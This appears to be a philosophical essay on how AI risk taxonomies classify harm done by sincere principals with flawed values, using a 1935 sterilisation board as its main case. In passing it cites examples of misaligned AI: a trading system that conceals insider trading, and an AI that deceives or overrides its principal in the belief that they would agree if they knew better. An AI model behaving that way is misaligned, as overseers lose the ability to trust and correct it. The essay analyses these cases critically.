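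The examples in Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), a set of notes for a planned paper, show how far the excuse would extend. A man called Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office, but if he watched for signs, he has done enough, because Rosen requires only ordinary prudence. Rosen then applies this standard to a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in a world where nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord may be as reflective as anyone can reasonably expect, and only a moral genius would have seen that he was doing wrong. The same goes for an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously would do the same.

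Rosen claims only that it would be a mistake to blame these people. He doesn't deny that they act wrongly or that their victims suffer an injustice. He contrasts the Sumerian lord with Thomas Jefferson, who he evidently thinks had access to the arguments against slavery. The sterilisation board falls between the two. Its views were mainstream in Sweden, but a sterilisation bill had failed in Britain in 1931, so its members could have found people who disagreed.

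### What the critics reject

Harman (2011) rejects premise 2 in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*. She credits part of her case to the philosopher Alexander Guerrero. Suppose Alice thinks there is an even chance that a powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She is plainly to blame, even though she doesn't know that she is poisoning him. So ignorance alone can't be an excuse, though a false belief might be. If a board member isn't sure whether it is right to sterilise someone against her will and signs the order anyway, his uncertainty therefore doesn't excuse him.

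That leaves people who are sure they are right. Harman thinks that Anne is innocent because nothing in her state of mind counts against her. A slaveholder may believe that slavery is permissible, but he also knows that he is enslaving someone, and for Harman that knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy. Building on Nomy Arpaly's work, she suggests that an act is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what in fact matters morally. A general wish to do the right thing doesn't count as caring in this sense, but a wish not to make others suffer does, provided that suffering matters morally.

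On this view, a person can think carefully, listen to critics, and still be to blame. One of Harman's examples is a businessman whose brother calls his practices ruthless. The criticism bothers him, so he discusses it at length with his brother and others, and he concludes that companies that maximise profits are better for the economy. Another is a man from a Mafia family who kills a shop owner for refusing to pay for protection, sincerely believing that he owes nothing to outsiders. Harman accepts that such people may simply have been unlucky in the circumstances that made them morally bad in some respects.

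Harman responds to the worry that it can seem unfair to blame people for beliefs they had good reason to hold. She argues that people who know what they are doing usually have enough evidence that it is wrong, and that a bad argument doesn't justify a belief merely by seeming convincing. She admits that she doesn't defend the claim about evidence, and she would blame such people even if it were false. The main support for her view is that it condemns the businessman and the others, as most people would. Rosen would deny that most people are right about this, so the two sides largely disagree about the examples themselves.

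Harman's view also makes blame depend on which values are correct. She thinks that people who yell at women outside abortion clinics act wrongly, but adds that if she is mistaken about abortion, the doctors who perform abortions are the ones to blame. So on her view, nobody could decide whether the officials in case B are blameworthy without first deciding how much hens matter. She excuses someone for a moral mistake only if a blameless factual mistake led to it. That would excuse a board member who approved of forced sterilisation only because his textbooks were wrong about heredity, but not a colleague who thought that a patient's refusal counted for little against the interests of society.

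Michele Moody-Adams challenged the idea behind premise 5 in a 1994 article that Harman discusses. People who profit from a practice have a motive not to see what is wrong with it, and they can avoid the evidence without noticing. Moody-Adams thinks they are to blame for this even though they never knowingly neglect a duty. Rosen can agree about people who deliberately stay ignorant in order to have an excuse, because they know what they are doing. Similarly, the *Model Penal Code* treats a person who is aware that something is very probably true as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. Rosen would disagree with Moody-Adams about people who don't notice that they are avoiding the evidence, because he would say they can't be blamed for what they don't notice.

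FitzPatrick thinks Moody-Adams finds this kind of ignorance in too many places. Aristotle may have had little chance to learn what slaves were capable of, because slavery kept the evidence from aristocrats like him. In case A the motive was weaker than a slave-owner's, because sterilisation was expected to save money for local authorities but the board members had little to gain personally.

FitzPatrick himself also objects to premise 5, and in the end to premise 2. His example is Mr Potter, the rich man in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who shuts down a small lender that poor families depend on. Potter considers this "permissibly aggressive" when it is really "reprehensibly ruthless". He has lived for years in the same town as people who could have taught him better, but he dismisses them as naive. FitzPatrick proposes that ignorance is culpable if someone could reasonably have been expected to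 correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so through akrasia (weakness of will) or through vices such as arrogance, laziness and dogmatism. Potter would never rely on a single firm of analysts with a vested interest when studying the stock market, and he could have applied the same standard to his moral opinions.

Harman suggests that Rosen would treat arrogance as one more case of ignorance, because an arrogant man believes that other people's views aren't worth his time. The search for a blameworthy moment would then have to go back further. FitzPatrick replies that the search can stop once it reaches something the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. The demand for akrasia was plausible only as an account of what we can reasonably expect of people, and Potter's case shows that it is a poor account.

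Harman sides with FitzPatrick against Rosen here but thinks FitzPatrick makes ethics too easy. He assumes that Potter must have been careless, because nobody who thought properly about business could reach Potter's view. Harman knows of plenty of businesspeople who have thought about it seriously and reached exactly that view. She writes in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019) that people who are trying to live morally go wrong. FitzPatrick does make exceptions for indoctrination, some historical societies, and questions where the morality or the facts are difficult, and he admits he has no clear criterion for drawing the line.

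FitzPatrick's test is the most useful of these for deciding who is careless, because one can apply it by looking at what a person did and could have done. Harman's observation explains why someone who passes the test may still have bad values.

### Blame without an intention to harm

Many people with terrible values are innocent if Rosen is right, but far fewer are if Harman is. Either way, a principal with flawed values can be sincere, because sincerity requires only meaning well and taking reasonable care. Harman's businessman does both, and she still blames him. The members of the sterilisation board could likewise be as careful as anyone might ask and still deserve blame for caring too little about the women they sterilised.

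Their blameworthiness would not show that they intended to harm anybody. The father in 1952 treats his daughters unfairly, and they may be right to resent it, but he does not want them to do badly in life. Mason (2015) separates these judgements by distinguishing two kinds of blameworthiness. The ordinary kind requires a person to know that they are doing wrong. The other applies to people whose moral ignorance itself indicates a bad will, though unfortunate formative circumstances can lessen their blame. Someone could be to blame in this second way throughout a career without ever acting against their conscience.

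### People who see the risk and take it

Writers on AI risk have also noticed that some harm is neither malicious nor an honest accident, but they usually have carelessness in mind. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or future, into these two categories. He thinks "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expects reckless and negligent deployment instead. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, and he doesn't think good intentions excuse them.

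Several readers disputed Krueger's reading of the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to be describing harm that is negligent but unintended and so falls between accident and misuse.

The sterilisation board's harm also lies between them, but for a different reason. Krueger's developers can have ordinary moral beliefs. They would agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and that they shouldn't gamble with other people's lives, but they go ahead because they expect to get rich. They are reckless in the Code's sense, so they fail the condition on care. Familiar remedies such as liability and regulation make their gamble less attractive. A heavy fine might deter the sterilisation board too, but someone would first have to recognise that it was doing wrong, and in 1935 the people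 who could have imposed the fine mostly agreed with the board.

A developer might take the same gamble because she honestly believes that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. She is not simply trading safety for money, and if she has tested this belief as hard as she can, she may be a sincere principal. But the belief is suspiciously convenient, and Moody-Adams would want to know how hard she looked for evidence against it. Another of Krueger's commenters, Rob Bensinger, raised a concern closer to the case of the sterilisation board. He worried more about AI developers who lack moral humility and might damage humanity's long-term potential than about outright totalitarianism.

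### How much care a powerful AI demands

Rosen's standard of ordinary prudence requires more care when the stakes are higher. In his notes, he supposes that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, and excuses him only on the assumption that Truman reviewed the moral arguments as carefully as such a grave decision required. A walker who might stray onto someone's land needs to take much less care.

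By the same reasoning, a principal with a powerful AI owes more care than one without. Suppose a month of talking to critics has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing that one of the criteria for sterilisation is wrong. If a doctor has only one patient who meets that criterion, the month would prevent a hundredth of a wrongful operation on average, and might be too much to ask. The same month would prevent an average of 200 wrongful operations if a board's AI were about to apply the criterion to 20,000 people.

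An AI also makes the inquiry easier. On FitzPatrick's test, what one can expect of people depends on their abilities and opportunities, and the board could ask its AI to collect the best objections from several countries in an afternoon. "We couldn't have known" would then be a weaker excuse, though it would still have some force, because an AI trained on 1930s textbooks might share their assumptions.

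The standard of care has to consist of steps that a person can take without already having good values. If only people who reach the right answer could meet it, a careful person with flawed values would be impossible by definition. Such a standard also wouldn't help anyone who has to judge a principal's care before knowing whether the principal is right.

The board in case A could have taken those steps without exceptional moral insight or knowledge of 1940s genetics. The members could have listened to patients and their relatives, including patients who could still say no even though the law treated them as unable to consent. They could have asked the doctors who hardly ever applied for sterilisations why they held back, and found out why the British bill had failed. They should have asked whether they would still sterilise people if the theory of heredity were false. Bennett's advice implies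 that they should also have been in the room when a patient learned that she could leave the institution only if she agreed to the operation.

The real medical board did little of this, and treated even the parents' right to comment as a formality. A board that did all of it would probably have sterilised fewer people, and some members might have resigned. Other members could have listened to a woman beg them not to sterilise her, felt sorry for her, and decided that her pleas, like a child's screams at the sight of a doctor, were no reason to stop.

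## Why the case is neither misuse nor a structural risk

When a member of the sterilisation board hears a woman beg him to leave her alone and sends her to surgery anyway, he clearly intends the operation. It is less clear whether he intends harm, and the obvious argument that the board doesn't misuse its AI depends on the answer.

1. A person misuses an AI only if they intend to do harm with it.
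2. A sincere principal doesn't intend harm.
3. So a sincere principal doesn't misuse an AI.

Premise 1 is a definition, and some writers prefer a wider one. Premise 2 doesn't follow from the meaning of "sincere", even though a sincere principal means well. The board in case A chose sterilisation, and its AI arranged it. Sterilising a woman against her will harms her, and the harm isn't a side effect of something else the board asked for.

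### Two readings of "intends harm"

Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta without knowing she was his mother. In one sense he intended to marry his mother, since that is who Jocasta was, but in the more usual sense he didn't, because he would never have described the marriage that way.

"Intends harm" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a person is trying to bring about something they themselves regard as harm, which might be called the own-description reading. It can also mean that they are trying to bring about something that is in fact harm, whether or not they regard it that way, which might be called the true-description reading.

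On both readings, "harm" has to mean something like unjustified harm, rather than anything that is bad for somebody. A judge who jails a burglar knows that prison will be bad for him, but she wouldn't be misusing an AI if it helped her work out the sentence. On this definition, a board member may admit that the operation is bad for the woman without intending harm as he himself understands it.

The true-description reading must also allow for honest ignorance of the facts. The official who pipes water to a village without knowing the water is poisoned is trying to supply that water, so without some restriction she would count as intending to poison people. A sensible restriction is to count only the features of an act that the person knows about. That excludes the poison, but not what makes the board's operation harmful, because the board knows it is making a woman infertile against her will.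 Harman's argument about blame relies on a similar point, that a slaveholder knows he is enslaving someone.

Premise 2 is now true if we judge the board's intent by its own description of what it did, and false if we judge it by the true description. Two people could agree about everything the board did and believed and still disagree about whether it intended harm.

The other cases are harder to classify. The ministry in B would be glad if its hens could live comfortably at the same price, so it isn't trying to make them suffer. It may know that they will, but it doesn't intend harm on either reading, unless confining a hen is itself a harm. The founder in C intends to stop later members from changing her charter. If that wrongs them, she intends harm on the true-description reading. But she doesn't intend the damage caused by the flaw in her creed on either reading, because she doesn't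 know the flaw is there.

Neither reading is simply correct. Under the true-description reading, nobody can escape the charge by sincerely thinking of torture as treatment. But applying it requires knowing which values are right, which is what people disagree about in case B. The own-description reading avoids the need to settle that question, but it requires evidence about what people believe, and they may have reason to lie about that. I expect the own-description reading to be more useful for choosing safeguards, because people who think they are doing harm tend to behave differently from people who don't. For example, the board makes its request openly on headed paper, whereas a poisoner lies about why they want a recipe.

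### The developer's intent

Shah and colleagues don't choose between these readings, and they describe misuse in different ways. In one description, the user "intentionally instructs" an AI to take harmful actions. That requires intending only the instruction, so even the food ministry would qualify. Elsewhere they describe misuse as deliberately using the AI "to cause harm", which makes harm the purpose. Their overview of the four areas favours the own-description reading, because it lists an adversarial user as the key driver of misuse, and the board doesn't think of itself as anyone's adversary.

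Both of their full definitions also require the harm to go against the developer's intent. This excludes a principal who built the AI, or one whose plans the developer knows about and approves. A Swedish developer in 1935 might well have approved of the board's plans, since its views were mainstream then. If so, case A isn't misuse on either reading of "intends harm".

The choice of reading matters only if the developer objects. Suppose the board buys its AI from a foreign company whose terms forbid sterilising people against their will. The board is then misusing the AI on the true-description reading, but only breaking a contract on the own-description reading.

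The condition about the developer makes sense in a developer's own plan, since a developer can hardly guard against its own intentions. But by this definition, a company that builds an AI to poison a city's water doesn't misuse it. The AI isn't misaligned either, because it does what its developer wants. So the two definitions leave out malicious developers as well as sincere ones.

### How other definitions treat the sterilisation board

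Other writers disagree about whether misuse requires an intent to harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines misuse as using an AI for "some malicious purpose". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, require that people intentionally deploy an AI to cause harm. Grey and Segerie both work at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), whose online textbook has a wider definition. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition* classifies a case as misuse if the AI is just a tool and the goals of the people using it cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, count any use of AI "in an unethical manner" as misuse, and treat malice as only the clearest case.

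The widest definition of misuse is in Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Martin counts an existential catastrophe as misuse if human decisions are its main cause and the AI isn't working against its operators. The Center's short summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, explicitly includes reckless deployment. The board is careful, so that addition doesn't apply to it, but the general phrase about human decisions does.

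| Source | What counts as misuse | Does case A count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* | Use for a malicious purpose | No |
| Grey and Segerie | Intentional deployment to cause harm | Only on the true-description reading |
| Shah and colleagues | Intentional harm against the developer's intent | Only on the true-description reading, and only if the developer objects |
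| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Unethical use | Yes |
| CeSIA | Human goals that cause harm through an AI tool | Yes |
| Martin | Catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions | Yes in kind, though it is far too small |

Each "yes" comes from a reader who already thinks the board was wrong. Most Swedish politicians of the 1930s could have accepted the definition of misuse as unethical use and still concluded that the board wasn't misusing anything.

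It is less clear how Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) would classify the board. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, they argue that aligning a very capable AI makes the AI less likely to seize power but makes people more likely to use it to do something terrible. They say an aligned AI will pursue bad outcomes if the people it serves have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". A sincere principal is neither thoughtless nor malicious, so their description seems to exclude the board.

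A more formal version of their argument leaves out motives and starts from an AI's alignment target, the group whose goals the AI is supposed to share. If the AI considers only that group's aims, there is no limit to how badly it may frustrate everyone else's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that giving others' interests no weight leads to misuse in most situations. The food ministry gives hens no weight, so B would probably count as misuse if hens have interests that matter. The board in A is a more doubtful case, because it may care about its patients to some extent, and its error is to rank their interests below society's. The argument therefore fits parochial values better than mistaken rankings. The paper's worked examples mostly involve ill will, such as users with nefarious purposes and governments that coerce AI designers.

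Aligning the AI with all moral patients, meaning everyone whose interests matter morally, could in principle prevent this kind of misuse, but only if whoever lists the patients leaves none out and ranks their interests correctly. The food ministry would sincerely draw up a list without hens, and the board could include every patient and still mistakenly decide that society comes first.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where an AI shares its target's present goals, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change along with the target's. They expect static alignment to make catastrophic misuse less likely, since people can't reliably carry out long plans with an AI whose goals may come to differ from theirs. In case C, dynamic alignment has the advantage. If the founder came to doubt her creed, a dynamically aligned AI would change the charter, while a statically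 aligned one would keep enforcing her old beliefs.

Their main trade-off still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. People can't carry out an elaborate plan through an AI that won't reliably do what they want, whether they are terrorists or members of a board that wants to find every person who meets its criteria.

### Whether to call every harmful use misuse

Calling every harmful use of an AI misuse would avoid the trouble over intentions. The board's use would count as misuse whatever its members believed. Nobody would have to prove their motives, which is an advantage because people with bad motives often profess good ones. A woman facing sterilisation might also find it strange to hear that the AI is working properly and that nobody is misusing it.

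Martin also argues for a wide definition because almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe. A definition that required people to want one would cover little, while bad decisions play some part in every such scenario. He also thinks that catastrophes caused by human decisions have something in common, since technical fixes help less with them and many don't look at first like problems for all of humanity. Both points apply to the board, whose AI needs no repair and whose victims are a minority.

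But the resulting category is very mixed. In one of Martin's scenarios, terrorists use AI to develop biological weapons. In another, companies sell AI systems they haven't tested properly, and some of these give wrong medical diagnoses. In a third, people become addicted to virtual companions. In a fourth, an alliance of Western countries builds a surveillance system to protect the world from dangerous AI and slides into totalitarianism. Its founders resemble sincere principals, at least at the start.

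Martin hopes his analysis will help AI companies decide which customers to restrict because they are likely to misuse the technology. The word "misuse" makes the answer obvious for terrorists but is much less helpful for the Western alliance. Martin warns that governments like those in the alliance, and AI companies that care about safety, could contribute to a catastrophe. If anyone whose decisions might turn out badly is a potential misuser, a company could keep misusers away from its system only by closing it to everybody, including its own staff.

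Widening "misuse" to cover all harmful uses also wouldn't ensure that people applied it to the right cases. Imagine that a doctor in 1935 uses an AI to alter records and keep her patients off the board's lists. A developer who shared the board's values would call that a harmful use and cut off her access, while the board carried on. People with flawed values will misjudge which uses are harmful, so a definition based on harm is least reliable in the cases it was widened to cover. They are more likely to recognise malice correctly. For example, the board and its critics would agree that a man who wanted to poison the village well was malicious.

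One compromise would be to keep a broad definition of "misuse" and divide it into malicious, reckless and sincere misuse. There is no strong objection to this, but it would leave open the main question of what to do about sincere misuse. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* describes technology as "an amplifier of intentions". In the board's case, the intentions are mostly good, and the AI amplifies a mistaken idea of how to act on them.

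### Whether the case is a structural risk

If nobody intends harm and the AI does as it is told, one might blame the harm on the situation as a whole. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk because people discussing misuse and accidents tend to consider only the last step before the harm. Their example is the railways of 1914. The trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them, but on one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a world war.

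Explanations in terms of misuse or accidents point to one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose behaviour made the difference. A structural explanation is more useful when changing one agent would leave the risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be better to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which defines a harm as structural only if many parties interact and no single change would have prevented it.

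The founder's charter in C fails this test. The harm would not have happened if someone had persuaded her that her creed was flawed, or that later members should be free to amend it. Changing one system would also have prevented it, since an AI that refused to block amendments would have left members free to correct her mistake.

Grey and Segerie define systemic risks, their nearest equivalent to structural ones, as threats that no single actor intended. The founder's case involves value lock-in, which they list as a systemic risk, but it does not meet their definition because she fully intended her charter to last. However, they warn that many risks resist clear categories, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in support.

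Case A is harder to classify. Changing one member's vote would probably have achieved little. If the whole board had resigned, a government that believed in the policy could have appointed another. A more scrupulous AI would not have prevented all the harm either, since the historical board did harm without AI. But it would have prevented whatever harm the AI added by finding people whom reluctant doctors would have left alone. The classification therefore depends on whether one considers the sterilisation programme or the AI's contribution to it.

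Case B comes closest to being a structural risk. If nearly everyone in the country thought animals didn't matter, a minister who changed her mind about hens would lose her job to someone who hadn't. If one AI refused to design the farms, the ministry could find another that would, so no single change would prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues also name culture, along with incentives, as a driver of structural risk, and a shared disregard for animals is part of a culture.

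Even so, the harm in B doesn't arise from how the parties interact. In a typical structural risk, the situation pushes people into choices they would rather not make. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. The food ministry is under no such pressure. It builds the farms because it wants to, and a dictator with the same values and no rivals would build the same ones.

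A small change to the example would make it structural. Suppose two countries both cared about hens and sold eggs to each other's shoppers. Each would like to give its hens more space, but if it did so alone, the other's farmers would undercut its own. A treaty would solve their problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that nations can cooperate on structural risks because all of them stand to gain, as they did from the Montreal Protocol. In case B, a treaty would achieve nothing, because the countries that could sign it are content with the farms and the hens can't negotiate.

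One could still stretch the category to include B. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* considers defining structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, but notes that this category would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that to him "structural" implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That is hard to apply to B if hens matter, because the ministry was then in the wrong, along with nearly everyone else in the country.

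Treating B as structural makes some practical sense, since a single developer can't change what a whole society values. But the test would then separate cases by how many people share an error. The harm from one founder's flawed creed isn't structural, but it would nearly become so if a million people held the same creed. The number of people affects who could prevent the harm and how hard that would be, but the error is the same.

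## Why the case is neither misalignment nor an AI mistake

There is a short argument that the AI isn't misaligned in any of the three cases, though one might say that something is wrong with it because it does the harmful work.

1. An AI is misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the intentions of the people who built it or whom it serves.
2. An AI that faithfully serves a sincere principal does what those people intend.
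3. So such an AI is not misaligned.

Premise 2 holds as long as the developer and the principal want the same thing. They want different things if the board buys its AI from the foreign company that forbids forced sterilisation. Under a literal reading of DeepMind's definition, that AI is misaligned if it arranges the operations anyway, even though it serves the board faithfully. This is reasonable, because the developer wanted an AI that would refuse and failed to make one. The case is harder when the developer doesn't object.

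Premise 1 is a definition, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is a good one.

### Reasons the designers would endorse

Shah and colleagues give a working test for whether an AI causes harm "knowingly". An AI's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or in the process that trained it. The AI doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as engineers could train a probe, a small program that reads the AI's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If an AI makes a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the harm has an extrinsic reason and the joke is a mistake.

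One of their examples of misalignment is a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups. Engineers might find that part of the model marks applicants down for belonging to such a group. That is an intrinsic reason, and engineers at most banks today would not endorse it. But suppose the bank's founders sincerely believed that these people shouldn't own houses, and designed the system accordingly. The same model could then reject the same applicants for the same reason without counting as misaligned.

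The sterilisation board is in the same position as the founders. Suppose its AI lists a woman for sterilisation because her file calls her "feeble-minded" and she has three children on poor relief. A probe could detect both factors, and the board would recognise them as its own criteria.

The test applies differently to an AI's sincere beliefs than to its designers'. Shah and colleagues describe a trading AI whose training rewards it for making money and punishes insider trading only when someone catches it. The AI may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but it is still misaligned. A board member could acquire his convictions in a similar way, if his colleagues praised him whenever he saved money on poor relief and nobody he respected complained. But his convictions don't count as a defect under the test, because he is one of the people whose endorsement it relies on.

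The wording leaves some room for a stricter reading. Shah and colleagues write that one could rule out misalignment by knowing everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and "always correctly" endorsing them. The board can do this if "correctly" means in line with the overseers' own aims, but not if it means in line with what is right. Even on the second reading, its AI would not necessarily be misaligned, because meeting this condition is sufficient to rule out misalignment but not necessary.

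### Why it isn't a mistake either

The definition of an AI mistake also depends on the developer's intentions, since it covers only harm that the developer did not intend. The user must not have asked for the harm or intended it either. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

The board's AI could make mistakes of this kind. If a girl's file doesn't say that she is deaf, the AI might mistake her silence for mental deficiency and put her on the list, and the board would want to know about the error. But the AI makes no such mistake about the woman with three children. It correctly predicts that surgery will leave her infertile, which is what the board asked for. Training on 1930s textbooks may not have taught the AI that the operation is wrong, but the operation still isn't an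 AI mistake, because the developer intended the result.

Case B is harder to classify. The food ministry isn't trying to make its hens suffer, so their suffering is literally an unintended harm. If the AI chose a breed without knowing that the birds' legs would break under their own weight, it would seem to have made a mistake. But the ministry would keep the breed even if it knew about the legs. "Did not intend" should therefore mean something closer to "would not accept". Otherwise, the category of AI mistakes would include harms that the people in charge see no reason to correct.

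The founder's charter in C falls outside the definition for another reason. A mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, whereas the AI in C enforces the charter for centuries.

The usual remedies for mistakes wouldn't help with flawed values either. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make fewer of them. A more capable AI would list fewer deaf girls by accident, but it would also find more of the women who do meet the board's criteria. Shah and colleagues also recommend "shields", separate systems that check whether an action is safe before the AI takes it, like one that engineers used to keep a data centre's cooling within safe limits. The board could install a shield, but the board would decide which sterilisations counted as unsafe.

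### Gabriel's six targets

The board's AI is aligned with the board's intentions, but these are only one of six possible targets for alignment that Gabriel (2020) distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

- Instructions: the AI does what its principal tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: the AI does what its principal means by those instructions.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what its principal's behaviour suggests they prefer.
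- Informed preferences: the AI does what its principal would want if they were rational and informed.
- Interests: the AI does what is objectively best for its principal.
- Values: the AI does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society".

Gabriel introduces most of these to fix a problem with an earlier one. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI that understood his intentions would have avoided this, but people can also intend foolish or cruel things. Their behaviour is no better a guide, because they may be addicted or spiteful, or may have learned to expect very little from life. Even well-informed people may want to hurt somebody. And stealing may be in a person's interest without being right.

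The table shows whether the AI in each of the three cases would count as misaligned with each target.

| Target | A: sterilisation board | B: food ministry | C: founder's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No | No | No |
| Expressed intentions | No | No | No |
| Revealed preferences | No | No | No, though after her death there is no new behaviour to observe |
| Informed preferences | Yes for members who were relying on false genetics, no for the others | Only if facts about hens would change the officials' minds | Probably not, since she has already answered every critic she could find |
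| Interests | No for the board's own interests, yes for the patients' | No for people's interests, yes for the hens' if those count | No for the founder's interests, yes for those of later members |
| Values | No by mainstream Swedish values in 1935, yes by today's | No in a society that ignores animals | No by the founder's creed, and perhaps none by the values of members who grew up under it |

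The results for the first three targets are the same. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical", and an AI that promotes them will then do harm. Watching what people do might at least expose hypocrisy. A board member who signs orders for strangers but keeps his own nephew off the list doesn't seem to want the policy for everyone, but his behaviour also suggests that he does want it for strangers.

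If alignment means serving interests, the result depends on whose interests the AI considers. Gabriel's definition mentions only the principal's interests, and the operations do not harm the board members. An AI that considered everyone's interests would take the patients into account, but it might still sterilise them. Gabriel points out that it could be wrong to make a scapegoat of an innocent person, even if doing so would avert violence and serve society's collective interest. The board makes a similar error when it ranks society's interest above the individual's. An AI that added up everyone's interests would make the same error whenever the total favoured sterilisation. It would need a principle about consent to rule out forced sterilisation regardless of the total.

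The AI isn't misaligned with the last target, values, in any of the three cases, because Gabriel thinks that in practice an AI can only align with somebody's beliefs about value. He expects that aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs would often prevent it from serving malicious goals. In 1935 this would have kept an AI from helping a man poison the village well, because nearly everyone agreed that poisoning people was wrong, but not from helping the board, whose views were mainstream.

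A more precise definition of values doesn't help. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls Gabriel's definition too vague to put into practice. It defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental", so that researchers can ask people about choices they made according to their values. But "society comes before the individual" is such a criterion for the board, so an AI that learned the board's values by this method would copy its mistake more accurately.

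Gabriel wants fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, and isn't trying to identify the true morality. Such principles would probably rule out A if the patients had to endorse them too, but the hens in B would again have no say.

### The principals whose values survive reflection

An AI aligned with a more idealised version of its principal would go wrong in fewer of these cases. Aligning it with informed preferences helps when the principal would change his mind if he knew the facts, such as a board member who supported sterilisation only because of what he had read about heredity. Idealised values also include what he would want after careful reflection. A member who thought for long enough about a woman's pleas might discover that he cares about consent after all. An AI that kept sterilising people in his name would then be misaligned with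 his idealised values, although it was doing exactly what he asked.

That leaves the principals whose values would not change on reflection. They may include the founder in C, some board members, and the judge who thinks heretics deserve torment, as well as insincere principals like the ideally coherent Caligula. We don't know how many such people there are, because no one has ever had full information and unlimited time to think.

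Gabriel quotes Hume's view that full information and skill at choosing means are compatible with any goal. Other philosophers, including Kant and Parfit, have held that a rational person must also choose worthwhile goals. On their view, someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass is irrational, even if he counts them well. If flawed values are irrational too, they could not survive fully rational reflection. Gabriel sets this approach aside because philosophers disagree so much about which goals are worthwhile.

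Idealising the target also makes the AI harder to check. The board can find out whether its AI followed the criteria, but not whether the AI is right about what the board would want after years of thought. A medieval bishop might have come to accept homosexuality on reflection, but if his AI had told him so, he would probably have concluded that it was broken and had it fixed. If the AI had then acted on its prediction against his wishes, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind might also have considered it misaligned, because they list an AI that deceives people in the belief that they would agree "if they knew better" as an example of misalignment.

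Companies have commercial reasons to aim for something simpler. They could train an AI to satisfy people's preferences about how it does a task, people's moral values, or the values people would hold after reflection. Preferences about tasks are the easiest to learn, because a company can pay people to say which of two emails is better written, but people can't report the conclusions of reflection they haven't done. An AI trained mainly to do tasks well would draft the board's applications in fluent Swedish, unless its developer had also taught it to refuse.

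### Whether alignment should mean value alignment

One could object that these conclusions follow only from a bad definition of "aligned". It seems perverse to call an AI aligned if it helps to sterilise thousands of people against their will. On this view, "aligned" should mean value-aligned, and the sterilisation board's AI would be misaligned like any other AI that does terrible things.

One practical argument for this usage is that a company that calls its AI aligned may feel it has met its obligations, and a broader definition would make clear that it hasn't. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra shares this concern in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* but draws the opposite conclusion. She writes that even perfect alignment only means that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which isn't enough to make AI good for the world. On her usage, a company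 that calls its AI aligned is claiming much less. Both sides think companies have obligations beyond making AI obedient, but they disagree about which definition makes this easier to remember.

If "aligned" means value-aligned, however, people can't apply the word until they have settled the relevant part of ethics, which is also the problem with the wide definitions of misuse. This causes little trouble in A today, but it leaves B undecided. An engineer in 1935 who shared the board's views would have judged its AI aligned and an AI that refused to draw up the list misaligned.

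The broader definition also leads engineers to look for a fault in a system that works as specified. If someone tells them that the board's AI is misaligned, they will check whether its training rewarded the wrong thing or gave it a strange goal, and find nothing wrong. They could still train it to refuse, but that would overrule the board rather than repair its AI, and someone would need the authority to make that decision.

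In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano keeps his definition of alignment narrow, partly to separate the task of making an AI try to do what is right from the task of working out what is right. An aligned AI can still make moral errors, and correcting them usually falls outside his definition. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible but thinks it would bring in many problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques.

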